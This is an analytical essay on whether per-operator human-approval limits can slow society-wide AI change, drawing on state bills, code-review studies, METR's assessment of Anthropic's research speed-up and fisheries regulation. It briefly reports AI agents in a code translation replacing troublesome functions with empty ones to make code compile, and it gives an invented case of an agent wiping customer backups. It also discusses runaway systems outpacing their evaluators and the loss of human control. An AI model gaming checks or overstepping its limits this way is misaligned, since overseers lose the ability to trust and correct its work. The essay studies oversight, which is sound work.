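Several American states have considered bills to block or limit the replacement of workers in particular occupations, including teachers, nurses, translators and court reporters, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. According to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*, few bills about job losses passed the legislatures, and governors vetoed some of those. The vetoed bills included California and Colorado measures requiring human drivers in commercial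 delivery vehicles. Such laws might save the jobs they name, but employers could automate other jobs as fast as before.

Other bills would delay dismissals. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026) describes a New Jersey proposal that would make employers give 90 days' notice before laying off more than 25 people because of AI. Minnesota's version would add a 90-day period of transitional employment. The notice would give each worker more time to look for a job but would have almost no effect on how many are looking. If 1,000 people a month lose their jobs and the law delays every dismissal by three months, 1,000 people a month still lose their jobs after the first three months. Neither rule would help the trainees the bookkeeping firms never hired.

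A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would require employers to report every quarter how many people they had laid off or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash*. The bill would not limit the pace of change, but a labour ministry would need much of this information to calculate a congestion index.

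The closest thing to a limit on the total pace of change is a bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, which would forbid the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Because companies train and run their models on the same kinds of computers, the ban would slow both the development of more advanced models and the spread of AI through society. However, existing data centres would keep working, and better software would let them do more each year. The ban would also be very blunt, because a shortage of computers would affect a hospital's diagnostic tool as much as a system for replacing clerks.

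A tax on AI use would be more precise, and even Kumar, who argues against pacing, supports one. TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026), published nineteen days before his case against pacing appeared in the same magazine, presents him as arguing that AI should amplify human labour instead of eliminating it. A tax could make a firm that replaces its clerks pay for some of the harm it does to everyone else waiting to retrain. But a tax wouldn't directly limit the speed of adoption. If AI became cheap enough, firms would pay the tax and adopt AI just as fast.

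Legislators have understandably avoided a direct limit, which would be hard to enforce. Suppose the bookkeepers' government issued permits to eliminate 3,000 bookkeeping jobs a year, the most people it can retrain. It would need to distinguish jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a bad year. A new firm could open with no bookkeepers and need no permits, and clients could send their accounts abroad. The government could close these loopholes only by supervising ordinary hiring decisions in thousands of small businesses.

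## Whether a limit on each operator limits the total

Requiring human approval of AI actions limits how fast each operator can act, but it doesn't limit the total pace of change across a country. The total also depends on how many operators there are and how much each approval allows an AI to do, and an approval rule leaves both free to grow. Approval rules therefore can't substitute for a direct limit on the spread of AI, which would be very hard to enforce.

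### Four factors and one cap

The amount that AI changes a society in a day is roughly the product of four numbers:

total change per day = number of operators × approvals per operator × batch size × effect per unit of work

The per-operator pace cap limits how many requests each operator approves, but not the number of operators or the amount of work each approval releases. Suppose 10 million operators each approve 40 requests a day, and each approval releases a batch of AI work that would have taken a person one hour. Together they release 400 million hours of work a day. If the number of operators grows to 100 million and the batch grows to eight hours, the total becomes 32 billion hours a day, 80 times as much, although every operator still approves 40 requests a day, within the cap.

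A stricter rule could fix the batch at one hour as well. That would prevent the eightfold rise in batch size, but ten times as many operators would still release ten times as much work, or 4 billion hours a day.

For comparison, Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, combined labour surveys from 160 countries and found that people with jobs work an average of 43 hours a week. UN News (2026) reports a projected global unemployment rate of 4.9 percent this year, or about 186 million people, which implies that about 3.6 billion people have work. At 43 hours each, they work about 155 billion hours a week, or 22 billion a day averaged over seven days. Paid hours are somewhat lower, because Gethin and Saez include unpaid farm work, though not housework.

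| Operators | Approvals each per day | Hours of work per approval | Total hours per day | Share of the world's working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 1 | 400 million | about 2% |
| 100 million | 40 | 1 | 4 billion | about 18% |
| 100 million | 40 | 8 | 32 billion | about 145% |

In the last case, only one worker in 36 would be an operator. Even if these operators took weekends off, they would release 160 billion hours of AI work a week, slightly more than the world's entire workforce does now.

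Their approvals would not be very thorough. Giving 40 approvals in an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each. In the first two cases, those 12 minutes cover one hour of work, but in the last they cover eight hours, which leaves only 90 seconds to check each hour of work.

How fast the total rises matters as much as its size. If an 80-fold increase took thirty years, the total would double about every five years, and schools and laws might keep up. If it took two years, the total would double about every four months.

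The fourth factor, effect per unit, is the hardest to measure. An hour spent on an app that nobody opens changes almost nothing, while an hour spent drafting a plan to close a factory may change several hundred lives. The effect can also shrink over time. Most of the bookkeepers lose their jobs in the first two years of automated ledgers, but the tenth year may just produce more ledgers. Better models tend to increase the effect, since they can take on more important work.

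The number of operators alone is also a poor guide to the total, because it can fall while AI use grows. In the bookkeepers' country, the number of operators fell from 40,000 to 16,000, but each remaining bookkeeper handled five times as much work, so the profession's output doubled.

### How high is the ceiling?

However, a cap on each operator would limit the total if it applied to everyone and the batch size and effect per unit were fixed, because the world's population is finite. If all 3.6 billion workers became operators and each could approve 40 one-hour batches a day, they would release at most 144 billion hours of work a day, about six and a half times as much as people do now. Such a ceiling would protect people only if it were below society's capacity to adapt.

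Nobody has measured that capacity in hours of AI work, so this example uses an invented figure to show the difficulty. Suppose the world could absorb AI work equal to 5 percent of what people do now, or 1.1 billion hours a day. If 10 million operators each made 40 approvals a day, a batch could be at most 2 hours and 45 minutes of work. With 100 million operators, the limit would be about 16 minutes. If every worker were an operator, it would be about 27 seconds, and reading the request could take longer than doing the work.

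A batch size small enough to be safe however many people used AI would make AI nearly useless. A larger one would be safe only while there were few operators, and their number is still rising as more firms adopt AI. A regulator could keep reducing the permitted batch as new operators joined, but she would then be using the limit on each operator to manage the total.

A cap on each operator also makes every additional operator more valuable. A firm whose staff have used up their daily approvals can hire more approvers, perhaps in a country with lower wages. The rule would create some jobs but would not limit the total amount of AI work.

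A limit on each operator is most likely to limit the total in a profession that is hard to enter, because the number of operators can't grow quickly. Suppose the law allowed each bookkeeper to serve at most twice as many clients as before. Fees would fall less than without the rule, so demand might rise by half instead of doubling. The country would then need 30,000 bookkeepers instead of 16,000. If the other 10,000 lose their jobs over two years, 5,000 a year need retraining, but the country can retrain only 3,000. Levy Yeyati's congestion index falls from 4 to about 1.7, which is still above 1.

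This rule helps because it limits the total work each bookkeeper handles. If it limited only the number of approvals, she could put a client's accounts for the entire year into one request.

### What happens to batch size in practice

Software development is a good source of evidence because programmers keep detailed records of who approved what. On most teams, a programmer submits changes as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before anyone merges it into the main program. Software is also where AI tools are most advanced, so other kinds of work may follow the same path later or not at all.

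*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

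The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The company also had more people submitting code, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The three factors that are easiest to count had all increased together.

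The reviewers had something like a natural limit on their pace. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, but the number she approved without commenting roughly doubled. The company also let much of the work skip human review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting software approve some changes automatically.

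Each reviewer did about as much careful reading as before, but the company's output still tripled. The people in charge had a goal to meet and could work around the reviewers' limited attention. A law requiring a person to approve every change would have ruled out automatic approval, but the company could still have complied through more silent approvals and larger pull requests.

The larger volume did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that neither measure would reveal code that is hard to maintain or that causes a breakdown later. The merge rate is an especially weak sign of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. Still, a manager who sees steady figures has a good reason to let batches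 grow further.

The researchers are cautious about how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. Their main estimate of AI's effect, based on comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, was a 1.46-fold rise. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on how much its staff could spend on AI tools.

### One approval for a million lines

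*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a far larger batch. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was crashing and leaking memory too often, partly because the language it was written in, Zig, left programmers to release memory by hand. Rust, another language, automatically prevents many of the mistakes that result. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought translating them would take three engineers who knew the program well about a year.

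With an unreleased Claude model, the translation took one engineer 11 days. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a piece of code, two others checked it for faults, and a fourth made corrections. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

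Sumner watched the process and read samples of the output. When something went wrong, he generally changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, the agents were overwriting one another's work. Later, when he asked them to make the code compile, some of them replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. He merged the new version after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million separate checks. The merge added 1,009,272 lines, which would have taken him 35 eight-hour days to read at one line per second.

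If three engineers work 2,000 hours each in a year, that one approval released about 6,000 hours of work, 750 times the larger batch in the worked example. At 6,000 hours each, about 67,000 approvals a day would release the same 400 million hours that took 400 million approvals in the first case.

Sumner's approval was more than a formality, because he made many smaller decisions along the way and knew the original program better than anyone. The translation caused 19 known new faults, all of which his team has fixed, and the new version fixes 128 old ones. These claims come from an Anthropic employee and concern an Anthropic model, but outsiders can check some of them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found convincing signs that it was already running on the Rust version.

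The project was also unusually easy to check because it had an old program to compare the new one with and an enormous set of tests that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. A batch can grow very large when software can do most of the checking. A new tax policy has no test suite, so an official who approved 6,000 hours of work on one would have to read that work or trust it.

### Bottlenecks further on

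Writing and approving code are only two of the steps between an idea and a product that people use. Sumner merged his translation in May 2026, but Claude Code did not switch to it until mid-June, and in early July Bun's other users could still get it only as a preview. His team spent part of that time on 11 rounds of security review.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra work makes it through these later steps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, which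 are finished versions for others to use.

The economists explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much extra output from one stage helps the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, no amount of extra code could make up for a shortage of reviewers. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to zero.

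A simple version of the model shows how strongly this holds back the total. Let X be the amount of code that reaches a stage and H the human effort available there, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important, an assumption made here for simplicity, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If code increases tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount of code would add little more. Several such stages in a row can reduce a very large amount of code to a modest number of finished products.

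This is good evidence for the view that society limits its own speed. It also suggests that a per-operator cap could limit the total quite well if the operator works at a stage that nobody can automate or avoid. That condition failed at the company that He and colleagues studied, where human review was the bottleneck, so the company handed much of the reviewing to AI. In the model, this is like raising H along with X, which lets output grow freely until it reaches the next stage that depends on people.

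The estimates also describe the average developer, so the total depends on how many developers there are. If ten times as many people wrote software and each put out 30 percent more releases, there would be 13 times as many releases. Each release can also contain more code. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose about seventeenfold. If all of that code had reached users, the average release would have been about 13 times as large. Much of it probably never did, but an official who counted releases could not tell how much had.

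The effect per unit of work seems to have fallen. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no rise in their use during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. People have limited time for apps, so most of the extra ones changed very little.

However, the study does not cover software that companies write for their own use. A program that automates a firm's accounts department doesn't need to find an audience in an app store, because the firm can tell its staff to use it. He and colleagues studied one company and found that AI raised output by about 44 percent in newer collections of code but only about 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to rule out chance. Old code may be the more lasting bottleneck, because many banks and governments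 depend on very old software.

Cost also limits the total. Sumner put the cost of his translation at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $27.50 for each of the 6,000 hours. At that price, the 400 million hours a day in the first case would cost $11 billion a day. The 32 billion hours in the last case would cost $880 billion a day, more than the world economy produces. Most work would not need such an expensive model, and prices may fall a great deal. But for now the cost of computing probably limits the total more than human approval does, and that limit will weaken as AI gets cheaper.

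### Days at sea

Fisheries managers have long experience with the difference between limiting each user and limiting a total. One way to protect fish is to restrict how many days a year each boat may spend at sea. Another is to set a total allowable catch, and to stop or penalise fishing that goes over it. The first method controls only one part of the total:

total catch = number of boats × days at sea per boat × catch per day

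A skipper who may fish on fewer days has a strong reason to catch more each day, with a stronger engine, better sonar or a larger net. If the government cuts fishing days by 20 percent and the average boat then catches 25 percent more per day, the total catch does not change.

New England tried to restore its groundfish, species such as cod and flounder that live near the seabed, partly by limiting the days boats could spend at sea. A rule published in the Federal Register (2004) cut each boat's days below its historical baseline. Managers later compared the rate at which fishing killed each stock in 2005 with their target for 2006. According to a government notice reposted by vLex, a legal database, the rate for some stocks had fallen since 2004 but was still too high. Cod in the Gulf of Maine was among the stocks that needed further cuts.

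The limits on days had probably done some good, but they hadn't brought the totals down to the targets. Managers may have allowed too many days in the first place, so the missed targets don't prove that skippers were catching more per day. It is easy to set a limit too high when it applies to something other than what managers want to control.

In 2010, the managers added a limit on the total catch. A new rule, available from GovInfo, required an annual catch limit for each stock and "accountability measures" for catches that exceeded it. Cronin and Labaree (2020) explain in *Community Perspective*, a report on meetings in the region's fishing ports, that boats could now join a "sector", a group that shares an allotted part of the catch. The rule exempted boats in a sector from the limits on days at sea. With a limit on the catch itself, the managers had much less reason to limit each boat's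 time at sea.

The new system seems to have controlled the catch better. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency responsible, published five sets of results from New England programmes of this kind, and none shows a catch above the annual limit. In one, boats landed 99 percent of their quota. But a fleet can stay within a limit that is too high, or fall short of one because too few fish are left to catch. The groundfish fishery still had annual catch limits in 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

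Limits on each boat can still be useful under a limit on the total. For the 2026 halibut season off Washington, Oregon and California, NOAA Fisheries set a total of 261,211 pounds, limited each vessel's catch and opened the fishery for less than three days at a time. The vessel limits spread the catch among the boats and keep the fleet from using up the total all at once. Under an aggregate limit on AI, approval rules could similarly slow each operator enough for a regulator to see the total approaching its limit.

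But a regulator of AI would have a harder job than a fisheries manager. The catch can be weighed at port, and biologists can estimate, though often badly, how many fish a stock can lose. AI work has no such direct measure, and the nearest equivalent is a record of how much computing power each customer used. The bookkeepers' government would learn very little from that record, because it wouldn't show whether the computers were drafting ledgers or translating novels.

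## Whether the two dangers can be kept apart

Because approval rules don't limit the overall speed of change, a government could keep them for runaway systems and deal with society-wide acceleration in some other way. This would work well only if the two dangers were separate. In principle they are, because either can occur without the other.

| | Society can keep up | Society changes too fast |
|---|---|---|
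| People keep control of the system | Over fifteen years, hospitals adopt a tool that flags bleeding on brain scans, and a radiologist checks each result. | Within two years, nearly all of a country's 40,000 bookkeepers adopt an AI system, and they check every entry. |
| The system outruns its overseers | An engineer's agent wipes the customer backups overnight, and one company suffers. | An AI company lets its models build their successors unsupervised and sells each new one at once. Clerks, translators and paralegals lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. |

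These are invented cases, but the attack on Hugging Face belongs beside the engineer's agent, because it hardly changed anyone's work or daily life.

One danger can make a different one more likely, as drought does with wildfire. If a runaway system tends to speed up change in society, or a rapidly changing society tends to lose control of its AI systems, a policy for one danger has to take account of the other.

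### Speeding up with people in charge

Anthropic is probably the best-documented case of a laboratory that has sped up while people direct the work.

Staff at the nonprofit METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of those who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

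Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is consistent with a twofold total speed-up, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

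People were still running the research. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes human researchers as still in control. METR studied the acceleration and its causes, not whether a person approved every step, so its findings are an imperfect test of an approval rule. But if its estimate is right, a laboratory can double its speed without removing people from the research.

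The amount of work behind each approval can grow, as it can in society as a whole. A researcher who still approves five experiments a week makes faster progress if AI designs better experiments and does more between approvals.

The estimate could be too high. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's acknowledgement that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that software can grade, not to messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions another possible reason: the company's progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

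Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast, because 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12) is about 2.

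Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as they used to. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation assumes that a new line of code is as good and as concise as an old one, which is doubtful. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but its public statements were firmer than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated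 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Anthropic has since published other estimates in its system cards, the technical documents released with new models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Thezvi concedes that, based on the released models alone, someone could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

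The figure of 1.97 is just below 2, which Anthropic had made a threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time AI lets the company make two years of progress in one, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

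Unlike an approval rule, this threshold applies to the pace of the whole laboratory, so it is better suited to a speed-up in which people still take part. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

### A runaway made of approved steps

Doubling the pace of research does not by itself create a runaway system, because the overseers may still keep up. But the overseers could fall behind even if a person approved every change.

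If 500 employees at a laboratory each approve 20 changes a day, they approve about 600,000 changes in three months. Each employee can judge whether a change makes the training software faster or raises a test score. But the finished model's behaviour depends on all the changes together, which no employee judges when approving a single change.

Suppose also that evaluators need 90 days to understand a new model. If the laboratory builds one every 180 days, the evaluators finish 90 days before the next arrives. If the pace doubles, they finish just as the next arrives. If it doubles again, to one every 45 days, the laboratory builds two more models in the time they take to understand one. At all three speeds, no employee approves more than 20 changes a day.

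Evaluators may already be short of time. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training two unreleased models between August and October. The comparison is loose because METR was studying the pace of research rather than trying to understand a particular model. Still, METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, even though it had unusually good access.

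A cap on each operator's pace can therefore fail to stop a runaway system for the same reason that it fails to stop society-wide acceleration. Many people's approvals together produce a line of models, much as they produce the decline of bookkeeping as a profession.

The laboratory has an advantage over the bookkeepers' country because somebody is in charge of it. That person can halt the whole project or insist on deciding separately about each new model. This authority protects people only if the person is willing to hold back a valuable model until the evaluators have finished.

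### Will the acceleration sustain itself?

How far the laboratory can get ahead of its evaluators depends on whether each gain from AI research leads to further gains. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: a more capable model supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model.

In a simple model, the strength of the loop determines whether research effort levels off. Suppose each doubling of research effort improves the models enough to cause k further doublings, with no extra computers. If k is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − k) = 2 doublings, so research effort levels off at four times its original amount. If k is 0.7, it levels off at about ten times. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and research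 keeps speeding up until something outside the loop stops it.

METR's findings strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately persuaded him that progress will then keep accelerating. Better models have added much more research labour than he expected, but researchers also need computers to run their experiments. The twofold speed-up rules out the most pessimistic views about such bottlenecks, although a shortage of computers could still appear later. If experiments had to wait for computers, abundant AI labour would not raise k above 1.

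Lifland and colleagues expect faster progress than Davidson's caution might suggest. They think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's findings, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

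In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidier than real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. This is a good reason to distrust a projection that treats all research as a well-specified task. But these data are weak evidence about Anthropic, which Naam says has not released data of the same detail and quality.

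The dispute may become harder to settle. In late November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A runaway can happen even if k stays below 1. A loop that levels off at ten times the old pace of research will still be too fast for evaluators who can only keep up with a doubling.

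### Does rapid change weaken oversight?

A fast-changing society could in turn influence the people who oversee AI. Competition would be the most likely cause, since a firm that approves larger batches of AI actions and spends less time on each batch can charge less.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm halves the time its staff spend checking each entry, and tax inspectors discover the resulting mistakes three years later. If other firms take fifteen years to adopt the practice, most will learn of the mistakes before they copy it. If they take two years, all of them will have cut their checks before anyone learns of the mistakes, even though competition is equally fierce in both cases.

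Evidence supports part of this story. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, review became looser after managers demanded twice the output. But the study did not test whether rapid change in the rest of society had put pressure on the company.

For AI companies, the argument rests mainly on incentives. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* warns that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive advantage, which gives every company a reason to remove people from the research process. The prediction is plausible, but METR's account of Anthropic shows people still doing much of the work.

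Competition has already limited what outsiders can check. thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts to METR's report. Besides the commercial reasons, he says the details could show other companies how to go faster. This concern is serious because publishing the evidence could make a runaway more likely. But AI companies might guard their secrets just as closely even if the rest of society changed slowly.

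Rapid progress can also lead to more oversight. McCandlish says Anthropic began the work with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The claim that a faster society will oversee AI less well is therefore still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by comparing changes in review times between professions that adopted AI quickly and similar ones that adopted it slowly.

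### Can slowing one danger slow the other?

Slowing the laboratories means customers get new models later, but it does not necessarily make the resulting changes in society more gradual.

Suppose the bookkeepers' system arrives a year late. If the country doesn't use the extra year to prepare, 12,000 bookkeepers a year still lose their jobs, four times as many as it can retrain. Suppose instead that new models keep arriving and each takes over the work of 6,000 people in another occupation. The country has retraining places for only half of them if a new model arrives every year, but for all of them if one arrives every two years.

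A lasting slowdown in frontier development could therefore help with both dangers. A single delay of a few months, such as the one forecasters expect from a 60-day waiting period, would mostly postpone the disruption. Even a lasting slowdown would take time to help, because existing models would keep spreading, perhaps faster than before if the laboratories had spare computers.

Slowing down might also give people time to build better oversight. The Straits Times reports Amodei's claim that delaying the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks let the company move staff to security and monitoring. He said they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The number comes from the company and doesn't show how serious the problems were. Anthropic could have moved the staff without a delay, though it would have had less reason to.

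A legislature or an inspectorate can't switch tasks as quickly as a company can. A regulator who needs two years to hire and train evaluators would gain little from a six-week delay. With a delay of several years, she could have them in place before the most dangerous models arrived, if someone paid for them.

Slower adoption might in turn slow the laboratories, because revenue from customers helps pay for the computers used in frontier research. But METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so a company with less money might still improve its models faster than it used to.

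One limit could thus serve both purposes to some extent if it made new models come out less often for years, although the country would still need another way to deal with the systems already on sale. A per-operator cap on pace is much less likely to serve both purposes. It could slow change in society through the laboratories only if it slowed their work first, and Anthropic appears to have doubled its pace with people still in charge of the research.

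## Which safety claims confuse the two dangers

Suppose the company that supplies the bookkeepers advertises its system with the line "A person approves every entry, so our AI can't move too fast." This may be true if it means that someone reads every ledger before it leaves the office, but it is false if it means that the profession will have time to adjust, because 24,000 bookkeepers lost their jobs while people approved every entry.

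Published claims about AI safety are rarely this crude, but some of them make the same mistake. Four questions help to find it:

1. Is the claim about a runaway system or about society-wide acceleration?
2. What does the proposed measure limit? It could be the speed of an AI system's actions, the capability of models, the time between models or the spread of AI.
3. Does the limit apply to each user, system or company, or to the total?
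4. Does the evidence come from single systems or from a whole society?

A claim is clear if its evidence, remedy and conclusion all concern the same danger. It is ambiguous if its wording allows two readings and the argument supports only one. It is confused if the evidence or the remedy concerns one danger and the conclusion the other. Amodei's waiting period, for example, is fairly clear, because it mainly targets runaway systems and limits how soon a new model can work on its successors. A clear claim can still be wrong, and a measure can be useful even if its supporters describe it badly.

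### Human oversight in the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, overrule its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control. The system's supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 mostly describes a person on the loop, who can intervene but doesn't have to approve each step. It requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have each confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

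This oversight is meant to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from using a high-risk system. Most of these risks, such as a missed tumour or an unfair rejection, are more ordinary than a runaway system, but they all come from one system that its overseer can overrule. A lawyer might stretch "fundamental rights" to include the loss of a profession, but the overseer could do little about that, since she can reject one system's output but has no say in how many other employers use the same software.

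Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for individual systems, covering the harms each one can cause. It doesn't address the pace of change in society. The confusion comes from people who cite it as proof that Europe has AI's speed under control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it won't apply until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for the rest.

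Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, compares the AI Act to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when governments examined individual banks but not the financial system as a whole. A bank that sells its bonds becomes safer. If every bank sells at once, bond prices collapse and all the banks become weaker, even though an inspector could reasonably have approved each sale. Fortunato thinks the same can happen when people hand tasks to AI agents. Each decision makes sense, but together the decisions can leave people with formal authority and little real control.

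### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

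To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

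This measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for a common limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A third weakness is that OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

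Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how widely people use a model. A company could keep its best model at the same perplexity for five years while its customers grew from a million to a billion.

One of two possible meanings of "control of the future" is that no AI system ever takes control away from people. Altman's explanation supports this reading, since he warns in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that systems far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Limiting capability is a sensible remedy for that danger.

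It could also mean that people continue to choose how their society develops. Altman seems to want this too. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and Brockman reject even a gradual handover of control to AI, whether accidental or intentional. Pachocki combined the two meanings when he said that people should remain in control of the future and not be "left behind by unchecked progress", quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

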